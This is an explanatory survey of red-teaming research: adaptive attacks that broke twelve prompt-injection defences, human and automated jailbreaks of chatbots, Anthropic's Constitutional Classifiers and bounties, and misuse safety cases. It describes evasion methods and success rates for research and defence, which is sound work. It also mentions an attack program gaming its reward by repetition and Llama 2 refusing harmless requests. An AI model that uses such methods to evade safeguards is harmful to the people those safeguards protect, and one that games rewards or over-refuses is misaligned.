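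The attacker makes the change δ that best serves aim u, and the trainer prepares for the most harmful aim in the set U. Ehrenberg and colleagues call this protection strategic robustness. If U contains every possible aim, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training, because an attacker who is satisfied with any error can do everything a more selective one would.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are six animals and four vehicles. Some attacks were designed to cause errors within a group, such as labelling a cat as a dog, and others to cause errors across groups, such as labelling a dog as a truck. The table shows the share of photographs that one type of network classified correctly.

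| Trained against | Unaltered | Attacker wants errors within a group | Attacker wants errors across groups | Attacker wants any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Errors within a group | 78.9% | 52.5% | – | 40.7% |
| Errors across groups | 85.1% | – | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| Any error | 79.8% | 49.6% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

The last row is consistent with the subsumption claim because the model trained against any error does at least as well against selective attackers as against an unselective one. But training against the attacker's actual aim does better, by about 3 percentage points for errors within a group and 6 for errors across groups. Training against errors across groups also improves accuracy on unaltered photographs by about 5 points.

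A wrong guess about the attacker's aim does more harm. When the attacker will accept any error, the model trained against errors across groups is 12 percentage points less accurate than the adversarially trained one. Judged on attacked photographs alone, it is the better choice only if fewer than about a third of attackers will accept any error.

Ehrenberg and colleagues also tested attackers with more precise aims, who wanted each class mistaken for one particular wrong label. When the aim was known, training for it improved accuracy by an average of 6 to 10 points over adversarial training, depending on how hard the attack was to resist. A model trained for the wrong aim was less accurate than an adversarially trained one against the worst of the other single-label attackers. Randomly mixing other aims into the training reduced this loss but generally didn't remove it.

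When the researchers trained the same type of network on 43 kinds of road sign, and only against confusions between signs of the same type, it was right 61.7 per cent of the time against an attacker who wanted any error. The adversarially trained model was right 53.9 per cent of the time, even though it had been trained against exactly that attacker. This could not have happened if adversarial training had found the best worst-case defence. Training for a narrower aim may therefore help partly by giving the network an easier problem to learn, even when the guess about what the attacker wants is wrong.

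## Chatbot defences tested by algorithms and by people

Ehrenberg and colleagues could list their attackers' aims because an image classifier has a fixed set of labels. A chatbot's attacker can type anything and may want almost any answer, so nobody can list the possible attacks in advance. Testers search for attacks using programs, people or both, and the results depend heavily on which they use.

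These tests cover prompt injections as well as jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email, a calendar entry or other material that the model will read while working for someone else. The model may then follow them, for example by sending private files to a stranger.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke work in four ways. Some add instructions to the model's prompt or repeat the user's request. Some train the model on known attacks. Some screen text with a separate detector. Two use a secret check to reveal whether an outsider's text has changed what the model is doing. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates close to zero. The designers had typically tested their defences on a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program not adapted to the defence.

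Nasr and colleagues used four adaptive methods of attack. The first was a program that used gradients to choose words. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks. The third kept a pool of promising attempts and had a language model write variations on them. The fourth was a contest for human red teamers. The table shows how often the automated attacks succeeded.

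| How the defence works | Defences | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Screens text with a detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Screens text with a detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Uses a secret check | MELON | 95% |
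| Uses a secret check | Data Sentinel | Above 80% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers mostly kept each original paper's own test. For each defence, they also chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they used the gradient program on only one defence. The study therefore shows that adaptive attackers could get past all twelve defences, but it doesn't rank the attacks.

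Nasr and colleagues argue for testing with the strongest possible attacker because a developer can tune a defence to score well on a published list of attacks, but real attackers will write something that isn't on it. They found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with a new attack. They add that no experiment can prove a defence sound, since a failed attack shows only that this attack failed. The most a tester can do is try as hard as possible and report that nothing worked. The researchers therefore want companies to tell human red teamers exactly which defences are in place. In their test of MELON on one model, the search program succeeded 76 per cent of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95 per cent with a full description.

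Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful in practice because they are easy to install and block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". Their figures support this for some defences but not others. The next table covers one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, working as an assistant on simulated office and travel tasks. The fixed attack is a single template published with the test.

| Added defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
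|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

MELON and Model Armor score equally poorly against the adaptive search, but MELON stops the fixed attack every time and Model Armor almost never does. The assistant completes about as many ordinary tasks with either defence. A developer who expects mostly copied attacks therefore has a good reason to prefer MELON, which can't be seen from the worst-case column alone. However, one template can't represent all unskilled attackers well, and a slightly different one might have got through. PIGuard does best in both attack columns, but the assistant completes only about half as many tasks with it as with no defence.

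### Five hundred people and one search program

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They wrote prompt injections in a text box and could see what the model did in response. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Most submissions failed, but at least one succeeded on every challenge. Success rates ranged from almost zero to 44 per cent, depending on the challenge.

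The contest and the search program shared 29 scenarios. With up to 800 queries for each, the program succeeded in 69 per cent of them, while the contestants together succeeded in all 29. Testing with the program alone would have made nine breakable scenarios look secure.

This doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the program, because hundreds of people tried and the program had only one run at each scenario. If 400 people each had a 1 per cent chance of breaking a defence, at least one would succeed 98 per cent of the time. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program beat the other two participants. This comparison is rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others. Nasr and colleagues expect the program would also improve with several independent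 runs.

With image classifiers, unlike with chatbots, a short program that follows gradients finds harmful pixel changes far better than any person can. This approach is unreliable for text because gradients can be poor predictors of how changing one word will alter the model's behaviour. Programs that learn from a score can also learn to raise it without showing anything useful about the defence, as one attacking program did in an experiment by repeating a phrase many times. The researchers say that human experts remain a valuable addition "at least for now". Their search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attempts, so a search with a better model might match human experts.

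### More access, fewer successes

People also beat automated attacks in an earlier test of different defences. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four defences built on the same small Llama 3 model by trying to get answers to 240 harmful requests. They used six automated attacks, two of which had access to the model's weights and gradients. The human red teamers, most of whom had tested several leading models before release, had only a chat window. Up to three people tried each request separately, for at most half an hour each.

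Against three of the defences, people's success rate was between 20 and 65 percentage points higher than the six programs' combined rate, which counts a request as a success if any program got an answer. Against the fourth, CYGNET, people succeeded with 70.4 per cent of requests, while its designers had reported that every automated attack failed. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly, because they couldn't run their own programs against CYGNET.

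White-box attackers can do everything black-box attackers can, including hold a conversation with the chatbot. But the programs that read the weights follow one procedure, which doesn't include conversation.

The gap may come from the conversation rather than from the people. The programs mostly had to succeed with a single message, while about 92 per cent of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one. But *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found that an automated attack that holds a conversation did worse overall than two single-message attacks with the same number of queries, although it did better on more robust models. Conversation is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

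The choice of attacker also changed which defence looked better. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than a related defence called RR, but people broke CYGNET more often than they broke RR.

The best attack program also missed some questions on which other programs succeeded. Li and colleagues also used 43 questions to attack a model that its developers had trained to forget hazardous biology. People's success rate was 39.6 percentage points above that of the best program but only 25.6 points above that of all six programs combined. The combination therefore beat the best program by 14 points, or six questions.

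A larger budget doesn't guarantee a stronger attack either. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on a weakly protected open model, using an evolutionary search similar in outline to the one in the contest study. A guard model, which checks both requests and answers, cut the search's success rate from 74 per cent to 3 per cent. A second attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, got past the same guard model 19 per cent of the time with about a thirtieth of the search's budget. Testing with only the first attack would have underestimated the guard model's failure rate by a factor of about six.

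Another of the seven safeguards, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was good at telling ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it blocked none of the prompts that the search had optimised. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard is strong or weak only against a given attacker, on a given model and alongside given other safeguards.

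### One successful attack or many different ones

The usual success rate counts a request as broken once a method has found one way to get an answer, so it doesn't measure whether the method could find a second. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) compares automated attack methods both by this rate and by how many distinct attacks they find against Vicuna-7B, a small open model. Each method got 30 tries per request, and the researchers recorded how often it found at least one distinct successful attack, at least two, and so on up to five. The second column below is the average of those five rates, so a method that always finds one attack and never a second scores 20.

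| Method | Standard success rate | Average for one to five distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 93.1% | 88.1% |
| PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5% |
| AutoDAN | 89.3% | 19.4% |

The standard success rates are within five points of each other, but AutoDAN almost never found a second attack. A developer who blocked that one attack could sharply reduce AutoDAN's success rate while leaving open most of the weaknesses that the WildTeaming method found.

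Part of the cause is how testers reward their programs. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat nearly the same successful attack. Once one attack earns the reward, training does little to push the model towards others, as with KataGo's self-play.

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by periodically training the target to refuse everything the attacking program had found so far, then restarting the program from its original state. Easy attacks no longer earned a reward, so the program had to find harder ones. Variety stopped increasing after five rounds, and the extra training added about 6 per cent to the running time.

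They then trained one copy of a small model on attacks from this method and another on attacks from GFlowNet, an earlier method also designed for variety, and tested each copy against the other method's attacks. GFlowNet's attacks worked 0.07 per cent of the time, while the new method's worked 31.28 per cent of the time. Only the copy trained against the new method, the broader attacker, was well protected from the other.

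This is close to what the subsumption claim predicts, but with a broad attacker in place of the strongest one. Prompts found against a small model also protected larger ones. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on prompts that the new method had found against a 1.5-billion-parameter model blocked 99.3 per cent of the test attacks, compared with 70.5 per cent when trained on GFlowNet's prompts. However, all the test attacks came from the automated methods in the study, and none came from human red teamers. The researchers checked that the trained model could still answer general knowledge and arithmetic questions, but not whether it had started to refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

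Variety can also conflict with realism. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, judge a set of attack prompts by three things: how many categories of harm it covers, how many topics it includes, and how closely it resembles what real users type. For the last of these they use perplexity, which measures how surprising a piece of text is to a language model, here one trained on real users' prompts. For P categories of harm, the score is

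$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \frac{\text{perplexity of real users' prompts}}{\text{perplexity of attack prompts in category } p}.$$

If the attack prompts are twice as surprising as real ones in every category, the score is 0.5. With a fixed amount of computing, improving one of the three measures often makes another worse. A program can succeed in more categories by relying on a few very effective tricks, which reduces variety, or by using phrases no real user would write. When the researchers steered their attacking model towards the way real users write, its prompts became more realistic but covered less.

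Hu and colleagues suggest choosing the measure to suit the purpose of the test. Coverage matters most for discovering risks, variety for training a model to refuse, and realism for estimating how often a product will misbehave with its users. A worst-case test is best for discovering risks, but it can greatly overstate how often the product will misbehave, because it counts attacks that nobody may ever send.

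Testers don't always have to give up success for variety. Guo and colleagues compared nine methods on eight models. Their own method had the most varied attacks on all eight and the highest success rate on seven, while a simpler version of it did better on the eighth. But the other methods' ranking by success rate changed with the target. On GPT-4o, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded with 49 per cent of requests and ArrAttack with 33.5 per cent, while on Llama 2 ArrAttack succeeded with 49 per cent and AutoDAN-Turbo with 45.5 per cent.

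### Who writes jailbreaks, and why

The WildTeaming method gets its variety from ordinary users. Its designers picked out 16,854 messages that looked like attempts to get harmful answers from two large collections of real chatbot conversations. Nobody had asked these users to test anything. With GPT-4's help, the researchers sorted the tactics in the messages into 5,688 kinds. They also examined 400 prompts from PAIR, an automated attack, and found 162 kinds, which is slightly more per prompt than the users produced. The average number of tactics combined in each message is a fairer comparison, and it was 6.3 for users and 4.6 for PAIR.

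People also share jailbreaks that work. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks that 803 accounts had posted on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these accounts, 632 posted only one jailbreak, while 28 posted an average of nine each and kept improving them for more than 100 days. The five most effective jailbreaks succeeded about 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of them had been online for more than 240 days.

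Sharing strengthens the case for testing against skilled attackers. Anyone can copy a jailbreak that took someone months to develop, so a defence that is weak against a skilled attacker is soon weak against everyone who copies the jailbreak. Sharing also gives blocking known jailbreaks some value. Shen and colleagues found that after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71 per cent of the jailbreaks they had collected succeeded less than a tenth of the time. The protection was shallow, though, because the most effective ones still worked 48 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent after light rewording.

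Some people can write jailbreaks without copying existing ones. In a user study for *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 92 people with varied backgrounds wrote jailbreaks. Participants without training in computing or language models could write effective ones, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often.

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attack language models about why they do it, in the weeks after ChatGPT came out. The group included professional security testers, academics, an artist and someone who kept the inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many were also worried about what the technology might do and wanted to expose its weaknesses. Some worked in the field or hoped to, and many mentioned the attention they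 got on social media for a good example. Except for the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack.

These motives may help explain why people find such varied attacks. Rewarding a program for success encourages it to repeat what works, but people who want to amuse friends or impress strangers need a trick their audience hasn't seen. They are also hard to deter by making attacks more difficult, because they enjoy the challenge.

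The interviews are much less informative about people who want to do harm. Inie and colleagues recruited the people most active in public discussions, then asked them to suggest others. All the interviewees said they had no malicious aims, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody was likely to admit to a crime. A person who wants help with fraud has good reason to keep a working jailbreak private, so it would not appear in the interviews or the public collections.

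Participants did distinguish between kinds of harm. An insult does little damage if its only reader is the person who spent twenty messages goading the chatbot into it, but revealing someone else's private information does the same damage however hard the attacker had to work. A success rate that counts each as one jailbreak doesn't reflect this difference.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

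The best evidence that attackers can be ranked by strength comes from Panfilov and colleagues, who had language models attack one another. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so they would agree to attack, and set them against up to 29 targets, including leading commercial models of early 2025. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using up to four attack methods on 50 harmful requests for each. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and kept the best method's result for each pair.

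More capable models were better attackers. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable targets were also harder to break, and success fell quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's. If the attacker scores a and the target t, both as fractions between 0 and 1, the typical relationship was

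$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate}) = 1.73\,\big(\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)\big)-0.79, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An attacker that scores 60 per cent is predicted to succeed on 31 per cent of requests against a target with the same score, but on only 8 per cent against a target that scores 80 per cent. An attacker that scores 80 per cent is predicted to succeed on 71 per cent against a target that scores 60 per cent. For attackers that use these four methods, testing with the most capable model available therefore gives a reasonable idea of the most that weaker ones will achieve.

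Panfilov and colleagues use the formula to forecast that human red teamers will become less effective as models improve. They represent a person by a fixed score of 89.8 per cent. Against a target that scores 95 per cent, the formula gives that person a success rate of about 11 per cent.

No people took part in the experiment, so this forecast is much less secure than the results for models. The researchers point out that people, unlike the four automated methods, learn throughout their lives and carry tricks from one request to the next. A test score also doesn't reflect what people learn from each other, and in the contest the crowd achieved a lot even though its average member mostly failed. The score may also measure the wrong skill. Success as an attacker correlated most strongly with results on the social-science parts of the test, so the researchers suspect that persuasion matters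 more than technical knowledge, and someone with no scientific training may be very persuasive.

The target's general ability doesn't fully determine how well it resists attacks either. Four early Llama models resisted attackers far more capable than themselves, probably because their developers had put unusual effort into training them to refuse. Llama 2 was also known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the same curve as other developers' models.

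Attackers can also become stronger suddenly when a company releases a more capable open model. Anyone who can run the model and remove its safety training gets a better attacker without becoming more skilled, while the chatbots already in use stay the same. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever a substantially stronger open model comes out.

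## Expert testers as stand-ins for novice misusers

Someone with no training in biology who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon may be dangerous without being skilled at getting past safeguards. Companies can't observe such people, so they pay skilled people to attack the safeguards and record how long it takes. Under the subsumption claim, if experts need dozens of hours, a novice should need at least as many.

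### Two filters trained from written rules

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, to refuse dangerous requests, but jailbreaks can get round this training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added two more language models as filters. An input classifier reads the user's message, and an output classifier reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it.

The training starts from a constitution, a list in plain language of what the chatbot may and may not discuss. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the work, gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A model without safety training writes questions and answers for every category on the list. The researchers then make more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another program generates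 new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers also add harmless conversations to train the filters on what to let through.

The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. Let t₁ to t_T be the tokens of an answer, meaning the words and parts of words that a model writes one at a time, and let y be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Training minimizes

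$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_1,\dots,t_k)\big).$$

The sum penalises the classifier at every token for a wrong prediction about the whole answer. The first term, weighted by λ, preserves the classifier's general ability to predict text. In use, the system cuts the answer off as soon as the predicted probability of harm passes a threshold.

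Sharma and colleagues designed the filters to stop universal jailbreaks because a novice would need one. A novice can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so the jailbreak has to produce correct answers reliably. Making a weapon takes many steps, so the jailbreak also has to work for nearly all of them, and the answers have to be detailed enough to follow.

### Thousands of hours of paid attacks

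The researchers tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. They invited 405 of about 800 applicants, including experienced red-teamers, professors and "motivated newcomers". About 183 were active over two months. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and a description of how the system worked, and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got all ten answered. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of an unprotected model's answer.

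Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no participant answered more than six, even across all of their own reports.

The prototype was too strict to release, because it refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that worked from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to rule out chance, and the system needed 23.7 per cent more computation. Some of the prompts were designed to get past classifiers, but they were still a fixed list, a kind of test that Nasr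 and colleagues had good reason to distrust.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a protected version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but then four participants did. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of them needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

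That average leaves out everyone who failed. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in all, or 925 hours per success. The conditions also favoured the attackers. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a novice would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so nobody lost a method that had started to work. The challenge was therefore a fairly conservative test of how long one novice would need.

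It was a weaker test of whether people could get any help at all. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got past the first question. The blogger Simon Willison had been disappointed that the earlier bounty set a single universal jailbreak as its goal, because a method that worked on only some questions would also reveal worrying gaps.

Whether partial success matters depends on how many answers the harm requires. Sharma and colleagues consider a project of N steps in which the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on the best result in the bounty. If the project fails without a detailed answer at every step, the chance of completing it is 60 per cent for one step but only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, for ten. Their own version also counts partial answers in the attacker's favour. A filter that protects well against someone with a long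 project can therefore protect poorly against someone who needs one fact.

### Later versions

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the first classifiers. Attackers could scatter parts of a harmful request through a harmless text, or get Claude to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a filter that checked the answer without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. To save computing, they then put a lighter filter in front of it, which passes on only suspicious exchanges.

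In the final version, that first filter is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's internal activity. Claude produces this activity anyway, so reading it takes almost no extra computation. For suspicious exchanges, the system combines the probe's score with the exchange classifier's.

The table compares the four systems. A serious flaw is a method that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Computing use is relative to that of the two-filter system.

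| System | Attempts by red-teamers | Serious flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary queries refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings are clear, and Anthropic says the final system adds about 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude. It is less certain that the final system is harder to break than the one before it. If the two were equally easy to break, testers would find 1.7 serious flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time.

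Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found some for the version without the probe, using substantial effort and automated tools. The paid testers were therefore not the strongest attackers available. This doesn't undermine the comparison with novices, who are presumably weaker than both groups.

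The probe may also have a weakness that human testers would miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated search got past a similar classifier every time, although Anthropic considers Claude's internal activity much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its answers. Anthropic's second filter may make up for this weakness, but the bounty with human testers doesn't show whether it does.

### The attacker that ASL-3 was built for

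In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It hadn't established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule it out. The part of ASL-3 that deals with misuse relies mainly on Constitutional Classifiers. (Another part, with its own list of hacker groups, deals with theft of the model itself.)

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the attackers it aims to stop as individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic expects such people to need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

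ASL-3 isn't meant to stop someone from getting a single, widely available fact, though the classifiers often block it. Anthropic also acknowledges that protection is weaker where a little help would be enough, and for routes to a weapon that it didn't concentrate on. It considers these threats less likely but isn't certain. The classifiers don't cover fraud or harassment.

The experts' results therefore apply to only one kind of harm, and the second condition for subsumption is that all the attackers threaten the same harm. A system can pass the test for universal jailbreaks even if a person who needs only three answers can get them.

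Tests by expert red-teamers also leave a gap for skilled scientists. Red-teamers are experts at getting past safeguards, which is a different skill from making a weapon. A biologist needs fewer answers than a novice, can spot the wrong ones, and can ask about dangerous work as if it were ordinary research. The time a red-teamer takes to unlock a long list of answers is therefore a poor estimate of how soon a biologist would get the few they need.

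In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. Anthropic (2026) says that the biological misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 involved older kinds of model. According to WDBO, a Florida radio station, Anthropic said its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, so it had aimed their safeguards mostly at content that might help novices.

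That reasoning works only while models know too little to help an expert. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced a much more capable model in June, with safeguards that redirect queries on some topics to a weaker model and were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic explains that it blocked almost all biology questions at first because sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

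By November, Anthropic was offering the same underlying model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as open to everyone, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and Mythos 5.2 as available to organisations that apply for access. A biologist's questions may look the same whatever their purpose, so it can help to check who is asking.

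### From hours of effort to expected harm

If experts need 50 hours to get past a safeguard, a company still has to decide whether that is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to turn those hours into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical developer and route to large-scale harm, and it has three parts.

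The first is the safeguard evasion cost curve. Specialists write a set of harmful requests representing the steps towards the harm. Each red-team member tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many that person has got answered after each hour. Let E(r) be the time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests, which differs from person to person.

The developer doesn't ban red-teamers' accounts during this test, because constant bans would leave less time for finding jailbreaks. Instead it tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A second red team, which tries to get round the identity checks, shows how much time to add.

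The second input is the time-cost curve, p(t), which gives the chance that a novice who works on the project for time t will succeed. Specialists use tests of what the model can do to estimate one curve for a world without the chatbot and another for a world with an unprotected chatbot.

The third is the willingness-to-pay distribution, f(t), which describes how long novices keep trying. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice has less than $30,000 to spend, and they count only attempts that last more than two weeks.

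To combine these, let Q be the number of useful requests a novice makes per week with an unprotected chatbot. Then r requests take r/Q weeks without safeguards, and r/Q + E(r) weeks with them. The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later:

$$p_{\text{safeguarded}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\big(r/Q\big).$$

If novices make a attempts per year and each success does damage D on average, the expected damage per year is

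$$R = a\,D \int_0^{\infty} p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

The uplift, or the risk the chatbot adds, is R with the safeguarded chatbot minus R without any chatbot. The developer releases the chatbot only if the uplift is below a chosen limit.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Novices make 100 attempts a year, half lasting 4 weeks and half lasting 16. Each week of work raises the chance of success by 0.4 percentage points with an unprotected chatbot and by 0.05 without a chatbot. Safeguards add three weeks to the time needed to get each week's worth of requests answered. Four weeks of work then achieve what one week did before, so the chance grows by only 0.1 points a week.

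| | Chance after 4 weeks | Chance after 16 weeks | Expected successes per year | Added by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.5 | – |
| Unprotected chatbot | 1.6% | 6.4% | 4 | 3.5 |
| Safeguarded chatbot | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1 | 0.5 |

In this example, the safeguards cut the added risk to a seventh because people run out of patience, even though the safeguards don't stop anyone outright. The method can therefore usefully assess a defence that only makes attacks harder, which a test of whether anyone can break it cannot do. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and errors in those inputs can greatly change the results. If novices were twice as persistent, every figure in the last two columns would double.

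### Better on average than a novice

E(r) is meant to describe novices, but the developer measures it on experts. The safety case therefore assumes that red-team members are "more competent on average than individual novice misuse actors", have comparable resources and are well motivated.

Clymer and colleagues support this by pointing to how the developer chooses and pays the testers. The developer hires people with a record of getting past safeguards, offers large bonuses, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. The testers own no shares in the company, since shares might tempt them to go easy on it, and they know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice would.

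The premise is reasonable when comparing one expert with one novice. In Anthropic's public challenge, only four of the 339 people who got past the first question also got past the eighth. Those four already had a method that had answered seven questions, but they needed at least three more hours to answer the last one. A novice without the grader would probably have done worse. But a novice may have much more time. Participants in the earlier bounty averaged about 26 hours each, while a determined novice might spend months. To account for this, Clymer and colleagues extend the curves beyond the hours tested and let some red-teamers work for months.

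But the premise compares individual testers with individual novices, and a chatbot with millions of users has many novices trying at once. Suppose that 10,000 novices each have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a working method. On average, ten will succeed, and the chance that nobody does is about one in 22,000. Now suppose that a red team has 183 people, as many as in Anthropic's bounty, and each is ten times as likely as a novice to find the method. The premise holds, but there is about a 16 per cent chance that nobody on the team finds it. For the team to average ten successes too, each tester would have to be about 55 times as likely as a novice to find it.

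This calculation assumes that the novices try independently. If they all copy the same few prompts from the internet, 10,000 people may make only a few dozen distinct attempts. And if a method takes expertise to find, a novice's chance of finding it may be far below 0.1 per cent. But the people searching don't have to be novices or want to hurt anyone. Clymer and colleagues point out that ordinary users may find and share jailbreaks that others then misuse, and Inie and colleagues' interviews suggest that many people would enjoy looking for them.

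The ten successes do little harm by themselves. In the invented example, if one attempt in 1,000 had unrestricted access, the added risk would rise from 0.5 to 0.503 successes a year. But if one of the ten publishes the method and every novice can use it, E(r) falls to almost nothing and the added risk rises to 3.5. The average expert's evasion time is a cautious estimate for a novice working alone, but it is far too high once the method is public. The added risk then depends on how long it takes the first person in the crowd to find a method and the rest to copy it.

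One experiment suggests that a copied method may be worth less than this. Anthropic split 24 people with science backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unprotected model, and the third had a protected model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the internet-only group, even though it had an extra day to make up for technical problems.

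The jailbreak seems to have made the answers worse as well as unlocking them. Cunningham and colleagues found the same effect on a set of difficult science questions, where one jailbreak cut Claude's accuracy from 74 per cent to 32 per cent and another cut it only to 49 per cent. Anthropic's trial had eight people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Anthropic also warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would do as badly.

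### Catching a method after it spreads

Clymer and colleagues' answer is to keep testing after release. The red team searches social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, as a novice might, and uses whatever it finds. A published method then shows up in the evasion curve, which raises the estimated risk. The developer also pays a bounty for jailbreaks, and buys them on the black market if a novice could afford them. It bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and checks identities so that banned users can't easily return. It retrains the filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

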